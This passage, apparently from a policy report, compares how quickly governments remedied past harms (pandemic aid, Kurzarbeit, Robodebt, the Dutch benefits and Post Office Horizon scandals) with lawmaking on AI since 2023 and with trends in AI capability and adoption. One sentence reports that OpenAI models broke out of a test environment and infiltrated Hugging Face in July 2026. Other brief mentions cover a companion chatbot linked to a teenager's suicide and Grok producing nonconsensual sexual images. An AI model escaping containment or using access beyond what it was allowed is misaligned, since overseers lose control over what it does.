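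Even the successful version paid only just over 30,000 people between 2009 and 2021, and fewer than 0.3% of people making new claims for unemployment benefits were eligible. Hyman and colleagues caution that the effects could change if the programme covered far more workers, who might then compete for the same vacancies. The programme also depends on workers finding another job. If AI could do both the $50,000 job and the $40,000 one, there would be no wage to top up.

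Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, is meant to prevent layoffs. An employer short of orders cuts its workers' hours instead of dismissing them, and the state replaces 60% of the take-home pay they lose, or 67% for parents. A machinist who normally takes home €3,000 a month and goes onto half-time would lose €1,500, get €900 from the state and take home €2,400.

Germany already had a short-time work scheme, Kurzarbeit, when the financial crisis reached its factories in late 2008, so the government only had to extend how long firms could use it. In May 2009 more than 1.4 million people were on short time. German output fell by over 5% that year, but unemployment barely rose. AI Frontiers credits Kurzarbeit with making Germany the only member of the G7 group of large, rich economies to avoid rising unemployment in the crisis.

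Other research gives it a smaller role. In *What Explains the German Labor Market Miracle in the Great Recession?* (2011), Michael Burda and Jennifer Hunt estimated that about 40% of the expected job losses didn't happen because German employers had hired cautiously during the preceding boom and had fewer people to dismiss. Moderate wages may have accounted for another 20%. Many firms also had agreements that let staff work extra hours in good times and take them off later, which made layoffs less attractive.

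Almut Balleer, Britta Gehrke and colleagues compared two parts of the scheme in *Does short-time work save jobs?* (2016). They found that the part that responds automatically, under rules firms already know, saved jobs at a reasonable cost, while the extra changes politicians made during the crisis had no effect on employment. This is good evidence for automatic stabilisers, though it comes from one country with an unusually well-established scheme.

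Short-time work subsidies suit jobs that will return to normal hours. In *Subsidizing Labour Hoarding in Recessions* (2023), Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's scheme protected employment during the crisis, but that weaker firms were more likely to use it. When the shock lasted, the subsidy kept workers in those firms and slowed their move to better ones. If an insurer had permanently replaced its claims handlers with AI, paying the insurer to keep them on half-time would only postpone their dismissal.

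### Errors by governments and their computers

Unemployment has causes outside any ministry's control, but in the next three cases a public body caused the harm itself and could have stopped at any time.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made an error that anyone could check by hand. The government paid benefits fortnightly, and recipients reported their earnings for each fortnight. To find people who had under-reported, the scheme divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her $13,000 averages $500 a fortnight, so the scheme's calculation showed $500 of unreported income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If she couldn't prove otherwise, the government demanded money back.

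In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that averaging income in this way "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. The Cabinet committee that approved the scheme in March 2015 read a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. A pilot started the next month.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department during the preparation of that proposal. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly calling the debts inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The Ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints about government, investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme followed the law. The Commission found that a second official had intentionally misled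 the Ombudsman. It didn't refer either official for prosecution because the key admissions in its investigation weren't admissible in criminal proceedings.

An administrative tribunal also rejected income averaging in many individual cases while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling could overturn only the debts of the person who had appealed. The government stopped using averages as the sole basis for debts in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, advised that the method was unlawful. By then it had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

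Refunds began in July 2020, 63 months after the pilot. Recognising the problem took 53 of those months, deciding what to do took two, and implementing the decision took eight. The scheme had broken existing law from the start, so slow law-making did not cause the delay. Politicians had formal control throughout, but their effective control was much weaker because they and the Ombudsman lacked facts that some officials knew.

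The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way to challenge them, and a body to audit the systems that make them. It also recommended that a new tribunal publish its important social security rulings, so that future patterns of error would be easier to spot. The commission heard from the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, a harm that no refund could repair.

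In the Netherlands, software was only part of the problem. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents must pay some of the cost themselves. If they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, officials often demanded the whole year's allowance back. A family that received €10,000 but had no receipts for the last €300 of its own contribution could have to repay the full €10,000.

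The authority pursued suspected fraud more aggressively from 2013. It used a risk-scoring system to help choose which applications staff would check, and the system counted a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk. But officials set the repayments, under a harsh reading of a law parliament had passed. The highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019.

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in 2017. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the judges as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned in January 2021, but the same four parties formed the next one, under the same prime minister.

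The state promised affected parents at least €30,000 each. Tens of thousands have qualified, and assessing their further losses has taken years. Some parents lost their homes or marriages in the meantime. More than 1,000 children of affected parents spent time in care, although Statistics Netherlands found no evidence that the scandal had made their removal more likely.

The British case lasted longest. The state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Some Fujitsu employees already knew that it could show false losses, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Postmasters, who ran the branches under contract and were liable for missing money, complained about false figures almost immediately. The Post Office insisted that the figures were reliable, and used them until 2013 to prosecute postmasters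 in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts across the United Kingdom wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office held thousands more responsible for losses that didn't exist.

Members of Parliament supported the postmasters for years without success. About 555 postmasters then sued the Post Office, and a High Court judge accepted their main claims in 2019. Even after the ruling, people with convictions had to get them overturned one at a time, and fewer than a hundred had succeeded by the end of 2023.

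In January 2024 ITV showed a drama about the scandal. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes the public fervour that followed. By the end of May, Parliament had passed a law that quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland as a group. The law quashed 611 convictions, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). The courts had recognised the problem four years earlier, but Parliament did not settle it in law until after millions of voters had watched it on television.

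Payment took much longer. A parliamentary committee found that fixed-sum offers took an average of 143 days, against a target of 30, and individually assessed claims took 450, according to The Justice Gap. Many victims came forward late. *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) shows that the main scheme had received 2,417 eligible claims by March 2021 and another 12,192 by the end of July 2026. Another 174 people hadn't answered official letters about their convictions, which a lawyer for claimants blamed on trauma and mistrust.

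By the end of September 2026, about £1,731 million in redress had gone to over 14,000 people, and 87% of claims were settled, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Some victims had died before their money arrived. When the inquiry published its findings, Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025) reported that the scandal may have led to more than 13 suicides.

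### What separated fast responses from slow ones

| Case | First harm | Official recognition | Law or decision | Working remedy | Never repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pandemic relief | March 2020 | 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | Mid-April 2020 for most direct payments; months later for some unemployment claims | Hardship during the wait and after aid expired |
| China trade shock | 1990s, faster after 2001 | Partial: a 1962 law covered job losses from trade, but strong evidence of the scale came in 2013 | Wage insurance pilot in 2002, permanent version in 2009 | Partial from 2009; lapsed in 2022 | Much of the income that former factory workers lost |
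| German short-time work | Late 2008 | Late 2008 | Existing scheme, with extensions in 2008 and 2009 | Within months | Part of the lost pay; jobs of many agency workers |
| Robodebt | April 2015 | September 2019, despite a legal warning in 2014 | November 2019, under existing law | Refunds from July 2020 | Deaths and years of distress |
| Dutch childcare benefits | By 2013 at the latest | 2017 by the Ombudsman, 2020 by parliament | Compensation decisions from 2020 | Large payments from 2021; further claims took years | Lost homes and broken families |
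| Post Office Horizon | About 2000 | 2019 | May 2024 for most convictions | Compensation from 2020, with 87% of claims settled by September 2026 | Prison terms, bankruptcies and deaths |

The visibility of a harm seems to matter a great deal to how governments respond. Everyone could see empty streets and closed shops in March 2020, and the government published new unemployment figures every week. A postmaster with a false shortfall saw only her own accounts, just as an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool sees only her own case. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still has not been able to establish exactly how many people suffered.

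A single, obvious cause also helped. Restaurant staff could claim benefits without proving that covid-19 had closed their workplace, but workers in the trade programme had to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and some failed. Postmasters had the hardest task, because the evidence that could clear them was inside Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu and the Post Office controlled. This resembles the example in which nobody at the finance ministry could check its AI system's forecast. Horizon did not use AI, so people can lose effective control over a decision without advanced AI.

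The victims' political influence is harder to measure. The pandemic threatened people of every class and region in an election year. Robodebt's victims had claimed welfare, and the Royal Commission criticised politicians for promoting a "narrative of taxpayer versus welfare recipient" (quoted by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry). Many of the Dutch parents had immigrant backgrounds. But postmasters were often respected in their towns and villages, and they waited longest. They gained influence when a television drama made their stories familiar, so their influence is hard to separate from their visibility.

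Governments that already had a way to pay people usually paid them sooner. American tax refunds and German short-time work both used payment systems that predated the crisis. British officials had to invent several compensation schemes, each with its own forms and rules. The inquiry recommended a permanent public body to compensate people whom the state has wronged, so that ministers wouldn't have to start again after each scandal. AI Frontiers similarly advises governments to improve their benefits and payment systems before AI displaces many workers.

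Cost affects governments' willingness to provide help less than one might expect. Congress approved about $2 trillion in two weeks in 2020, but let a trade programme that cost less than $1 billion a year expire. An expensive remedy can pass quickly if enough voters want it. Cost may matter more when a government has to admit a mistake. Robodebt was a budget measure that ministers expected to save money, so ending it meant giving up those savings as well as refunding the debts. When the state causes the harm, it also tends to hold the evidence, and the officials who know most about the error have the strongest reasons to hide it.

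Like the pandemic, the loss of half of a country's office jobs within three years would be visible, and its victims would be numerous, educated and used to voting. A rich country with a working tax authority could probably send them cheques within weeks, as defenders of the correctability argument expect. But the pandemic aid was meant to last until people went back to work, and Congress has never had to replace millions of salaries permanently. If AI displaced only a few occupations at a time, the politics might resemble those of the trade shock. Copywriters, translators and claims handlers would lose their jobs in different years, and each loss would have several possible causes, while everyone else got cheaper services.

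Six cases are too few to show how often governments correct harms in time, and choosing well-known cases biases the sample in both directions. An automated error that an official notices and fixes within a week doesn't lead to a public inquiry, so famous scandals make governments look slower than they usually are. Pandemic relief and Kurzarbeit are famous partly because they were unusually large or successful, so they make governments look better. There are also nearly as many possible explanations as cases, and several of them occur together, so this evidence can't show how much each one matters.

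All six cases also happened when most people's work was still needed. Wage insurance helped because there were other jobs, and Kurzarbeit helped because the old jobs came back. American workers could pay taxes again once the pandemic receded, and employers in the towns that lost their factories could hire nurses and shop assistants. No government has yet had to respond to a technology that could do the old jobs and most of the new ones.

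## What lawmakers have done about AI since 2023

Congress, the European Union and several American states have passed AI laws since 2023. AI has caused enough harm that we can now directly measure how long lawmakers take to respond, although the record is short. The time from the first well-known case to a working law ranges from under a year to most of a decade, depending on the harm.

### Intimate deepfakes

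On 2 October 2023, 14-year-old Elliston Berry of Aledo, Texas, woke up to frantic messages from a friend. Someone had used AI to edit ordinary photos of her and two friends so that they appeared naked. Within a day, students were sharing fake pictures of nine girls around her school, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Berry and her mother began campaigning for a federal law.

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Take It Down Act, a bill against deepfake porn, in June 2024. The Senate passed it unanimously on 3 December, The Dallas Express reported, but it then stalled. The Senate had to pass it again in February 2025 before the House approved it by 409 votes to 2, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Sen. Ted Cruz's anti-deepfake porn 'Take It Down Act'*. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, and publishing such images without consent immediately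 became a federal crime. Online platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to report the images, and must now remove a reported image within 48 hours.

If recognition ends when someone introduces a bill, the lag in months was:

$$L \approx 8.5 + 11 + 12 = 31.5$$

Almost nobody in Congress opposed this law, but it still took nearly as long to take full effect as the office jobs in the opening case took to disappear. The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. People were posting face-swapped pornography on Reddit by late 2017, and victims waited about eight and a half years from then for the 48-hour rule.

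A judge sentenced James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, to 15 years in prison for violating the Act and for related crimes, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Strahler used real and fake sexual images to harass his victims and had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio said. The Justice Department has also seized two web domains that published forged images, according to Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*.

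Platforms have been treated more gently. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces their duties, wrote to 15 large companies before the deadline to remind them of the law, according to FTC (2026). It sent warning letters to several unnamed platforms as soon as the deadline passed, according to The National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). Fines can reach $53,088 per violation, according to FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

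The Act would have helped Berry only partly. Her classmates spread the pictures within a day, so a platform could have met the 48-hour deadline and still removed them after the whole school had seen them. The law limits how long the images stay online and may deter some people from making them.

The European Union moved faster in a later case. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children. European lawmakers were already amending the EU's AI Act for other reasons, and they added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the images appeared, and it is too new to judge how well it is enforced.

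An agency with suitable powers can act within weeks. On 21 January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law against robocalls already covered AI voices. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, although a jury acquitted him of criminal charges. Congress still has not passed a general law on election deepfakes.

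### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities. His mother sued the company that October. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, 20 months after his death. It requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a person. A similar California law, which adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue, took effect in January 2026.

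Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in November 2025, before the California law took effect, and agreed in January 2026 to settle the family's lawsuit. Italy's data protection authority had already used privacy law in February 2023 to block Replika, another companion chatbot, from handling Italians' data, partly because of the risk to minors. Congress has moved more slowly. *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, published in The National Law Review after the November 2026 elections, still listed children's online safety among the measures that the next Congress might pass.

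### Hiring, firing and the EU AI Act

The response to bias in automated hiring has been the slowest. In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped an experimental recruiting tool because it marked down applications containing the word "women's". New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias every year, and began to enforce it in July 2023, 57 months after the Amazon story. In the next two years, the city's enforcement agency received two complaints. The agency relies on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make when they can't see the bias. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but when state auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.

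Older laws sometimes cover the same harm. In 2020, the tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One rejected applicant applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The federal agency for employment discrimination sued under a 1967 law, and the company paid $365,000 in 2023. The case was unusually easy to prove because the software used simple age cutoffs.

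Several states have gone further than the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in employment decisions. Colorado passed a broad law on automated decisions in 2024 but postponed its start from February 2026. The National Law Review now gives 1 January 2027 as the start date for both Colorado's rules and California's. California's legislature also passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad.

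The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI before it does harm. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so lawmakers spent much of 2023 adding rules for general-purpose models. The Act treats software that helps to hire, promote or dismiss people as "high-risk", along with uses in areas such as education, credit and policing. Suppliers of these systems must control risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act became law in August 2024 and was to apply in stages. Bans on a few practices, including most emotion recognition at work, began in February 2025, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models began that August.

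The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. But the technical standards for complying with them were late, and businesses complained about the cost. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It moved the duties for hiring tools and similar systems to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The Act's main protections for workers dismissed by biased systems will therefore start more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

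European lawmakers introduced the ban on fake intimate images in the same amending law. They protected victims of this narrow, shocking harm within months, but made people who face automated decisions at work wait another 16 months for protection.

### Job loss

Nobody can date the start of AI job loss in the same way, because companies cut staff for several reasons at once. Officials don't agree that large losses have begun, so the recognition stage is still under way. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers to state on layoff notices whether automation played a part, but employers have little to gain by saying yes.

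*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a June 2026 brief by Mittal and Manning of GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reviews six bills that members of Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. The bills would mostly collect data and support training through pilots, grants and tax credits for employers.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would make large companies and federal agencies report how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would set up a research hub in the Labor Department, track how workers move between jobs that AI affects, and develop ways to measure which tasks AI may automate. Employers would have to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, but could choose whether to share data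 on their use of AI, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Another of the six bills would create a commission to recommend policies.

None of the six bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Hawley and Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025, and ten months later PolicySoup's page on the bill still listed it in committee. By contrast, ten months after its introduction, the Take It Down Act had passed the Senate twice and was about to pass the House. The sponsors of the PREPARE Act were still asking colleagues for support at a hearing in July 2026.

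GovAI doubts that anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, or that trial training programmes could grow fast enough if job losses came quickly. Mittal and Manning call the bills first steps and would add stronger unemployment insurance, labour policies that expand as the damage grows, and plans in case the labour market changes drastically.

If better statistics cut the time needed to recognize the problem from nine months to three in the made-up example of mass layoffs, the total lag would still be 33 months. By then, most of the office jobs in the opening case would be gone. None of these bills would give a displaced claims handler an income to live on, although some might help her retrain.

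Congress may not have seen enough evidence to do more. Witnesses at the July hearing played down the risk of mass unemployment. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, said the early data on young workers in the fields most exposed to AI looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that some of the slowdown might have begun before generative AI. Others feared that AI would remove the junior and mid-level work that teaches people to do senior jobs. A company would notice this damage only when it ran short of experienced managers, perhaps a decade later.

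### The most powerful models

Several governments wrote rules for *frontier models*, the most capable AI systems at any given time, before any such model had caused a disaster. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of these models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 but signed a lighter one in 2025. Since January 2026, the California law has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

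In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. California's AI law was already six months old by then, though it mostly requires companies to disclose things. New federal rules would still need to pass Congress.

The White House has used its existing powers more readily. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A bipartisan group in Congress objected. The same month, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review. The administration could therefore restrict a product within weeks, without a new law, when it wanted to.

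### Congress in the autumn of 2026

On 8 September that year, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Within hours, Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said they agreed.

Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September, and the House had four working days left before members went home to campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, demanded a secret briefing on AI threats. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, warned against emergency legislation, while Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress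 stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

Reporters saw little chance that Congress would act on AI before the midterms. Shutt (2026), in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI*, noted that both chambers would be campaigning until mid-November. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that it was essentially too late to act before the elections, though a few senators were still trying. By the end of the month, the only AI measure that might plausibly pass before then was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

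At the end of September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. It relies on internal and external auditors to assess safety and allows for later regulation, but no court can enforce it and a company that breaks it faces no fine. The accord took weeks to produce, far less time than any statute on the subject. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing", according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

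On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their choice (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

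The new Democratic majority takes over in January 2027 but will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Jones Walker therefore expects hearings and investigations more than sweeping laws in *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026).

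In early December, members of Congress still had no clear consensus on the main ideas for a safety law, the Associated Press reported. Proposals included compulsory incident reports, continuous independent testing and a "kill switch" that would let companies shut down their systems. Members hadn't decided whether a federal law should override state laws, or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wanted to halt all frontier AI development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. In the lag model, slowing the harm this way can do as much good as speeding up the legislature.

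### Why Congress is slow

Congress has less technical help than it once had. In 1974 it set up the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave members independent advice on subjects such as acid rain and lie detectors. A Republican majority under Newt Gingrich closed the office in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, argues that members now depend too much on the industry for information and that Congress should rebuild the office.

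Lack of expertise explains only some of the delay. Congress still has its own research service and an audit office with a technology team. Senators held nine private forums on AI in 2023 and published a roadmap in May 2024, and a House task force produced a long report that December. Yet nearly two years after the roadmap, the Senate had not considered a comprehensive bill, as the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, complained. A better-staffed Congress might still write better bills. House members have started an AI caucus to investigate incidents quickly, and voters have elected Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws.

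Lawmakers disagree about how to regulate AI. Some Democrats want federal safety standards, while others want to license AI companies the way governments license banks. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who votes with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June 2026 that covered both frontier safety and layoffs. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. By November, Trahan was reworking a separate safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

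Committees also compete for control of AI policy. AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumers, so responsibility for it is split among them. When Democrats discussed a special House panel on AI after the elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

Other members are deliberately holding back. Johnson told CNN that if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. He wanted members to avoid panic, talk to the companies' leaders and treat AI as Congress had treated earlier technologies, without stifling innovation. If a Chinese company or army gained a decisive lead, American safety laws would do little to control its systems.

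There are good arguments for patience even without the rivalry with China. The EU and Colorado both passed broad laws early and then had to postpone them. When the EU first drafted its law, it barely anticipated chatbots. GovAI notes that overreacting to fears of job loss could waste money on the wrong problem. Existing law dealt with the fake Biden calls in 18 days, and a 1967 statute was enough to punish iTutorGroup. On this view, Congress should wait until it knows which harms existing laws don't cover.

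But waiting makes most sense if lawmakers use the time to learn. The PREPARE Act would gather the evidence that a cautious legislator needs before acting on jobs, and it costs little compared with a benefits programme, but Congress hasn't passed it either. State laws also help lawmakers learn, because they let the country compare several remedies. Some Republicans have gone further than waiting and tried to stop states from acting. In 2025 they proposed a years-long ban on most state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Trump then signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court.

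Industry influence is the hardest cause to measure. By Moran's account, six of the largest technology companies employ about 350 lobbyists, or two for every three members of Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors and by OpenAI's president, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers expected the June draft to fail, partly because some in industry opposed it. But labour groups also opposed it, for different reasons, so its failure doesn't show who had the most influence.

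In September 2026, three of the companies' best-known executives publicly called for a slower pace. If members were only following the companies, this should have made them more eager to act. Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and Johnson did not change his position. Their resistance evidently had other causes too, including fear of China. This is only rough evidence, because asking companies to slow down isn't the same as asking for a binding law, and the executives' lobbyists may have wanted something else. Associated Press found it unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

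Disagreement and deliberate restraint seem to explain most of the delay on frontier safety, where Congress has had detailed proposals to choose from. Missing evidence probably matters more for job loss, since members can't easily agree on how to remedy damage they can't yet measure.

### Whether visible harms get faster laws

| Harm | Early well-known case | Law | Start of main duties | Lag | Enforcement |
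|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake intimate images, US | October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | May 2025 for individuals, May 2026 for platforms | 20 and 32 months | A 15-year prison sentence; letters to platforms |
| Fake intimate images, EU | Around New Year 2026 | Amendment to the AI Act, July 2026 | December 2026 | 11 months | Too early to judge |
| Companion chatbots and minors, US | February 2024 | New York, May 2025; California, October 2025 | November 2025; January 2026 | 20 and 22 months | Private lawsuits under older law |
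| Automated hiring | October 2018 | New York City, 2021; EU AI Act, 2024 | July 2023; December 2027 | 57 and 110 months | Weak in New York City |
| Job loss, US | No agreed date | No federal law | None | Still running | None |
| Frontier-model accidents, US | July 2026 | California, September 2025 | January 2026 | Law came six months earlier | Fines of up to $1 million available |

Lawmakers acted much sooner on harms with identifiable young victims than on biased hiring or job loss. Legislators could understand what happened to Berry without statistics, and few people wanted to defend the images. Some civil liberties groups objected to the Take It Down Act because false reports could lead platforms to remove lawful material. But no large industry depended on such images, whereas a law on layoffs could affect nearly every employer.

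California's frontier AI law doesn't fit the pattern, since it dealt with a broad danger that wasn't visible when the law passed. But it applied to only a few very large companies and mostly required them to publish information. How many people a law burdens, and how heavily, may matter as much as how visible the harm is.

Voters and lawmakers can also respond quickly to economic harms that people can see. A higher power bill, for example, is easier to notice than the reason a graduate never gets an interview. In November 2026, voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and a few days later the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection for electricity customers.

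These comparisons involve few laws, and the numbers depend on the choice of starting case. Many bills on visible harms also fail. The Senate has twice passed a bill that would let victims of fake intimate images sue the people who made them, but it still isn't law. This limited evidence suggests that if AI led employers to quietly stop hiring juniors in one occupation after another, those workers would be in much the same position as applicants rejected by biased software, whose main protection under European law won't take effect for another year.

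## How fast AI is changing work and business

Whether lawmakers have enough time depends partly on how quickly AI is changing the economy. What AI systems can do, how much firms use them, and how much harm workers suffer have changed at very different speeds so far, though people often use AI's capabilities to predict the harm to workers.

### What AI systems can do

The research group METR tests AI models against skilled people on the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long a person would need.

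In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time close to four months, the fast case in the lag model. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026, so this measure can't show whether the newest models are still on trend.

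A 50% success rate is also much too low for most employers. Even when an AI system handles 99% of insurance claims correctly, someone has to check every claim if nobody knows which ones it got wrong. If a claim takes 30 minutes to handle and 20 minutes to check, the system reduces the time spent on each claim by only a third.

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes two tests from March 2026 with very different results. OpenAI built GDPval from common professional tasks that take people about seven hours on average, and expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index used freelance projects that take people several days, and the best AI system matched the human standard on about 4% of them.

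Newer models have come out since, and low scores can rise quickly. Tawil also cites ARC-AGI-3 as evidence of AI's limits. The test is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. The best model scored below 1% when the test came out in March. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions set by ARC Prize, which runs the test.

An AI system that can do a job may not replace the person who has it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could keep people working in AI research even after AI can do the work as well at the same cost.

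### How much firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. This implies a doubling time of about 28 months, the slow case in the lag model. Newer figures suggest slightly faster growth. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, from the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the Census figure rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026. At that rate, the share doubles in about 21 months.

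Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that the share of firms with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October. Among firms with fewer than five employees, the share was 23%. Because large firms each employ many more people, the share of workers whose employer uses AI must be well above a quarter.

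The Bureau has changed its question twice, which makes the trend harder to follow. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of large firms said yes that September. Reported use more than doubled in the five months after September, probably in large part because the new question was broader. In October 2026, after an executive order from Trump, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI. Willison wonders whether this will affect the answers.

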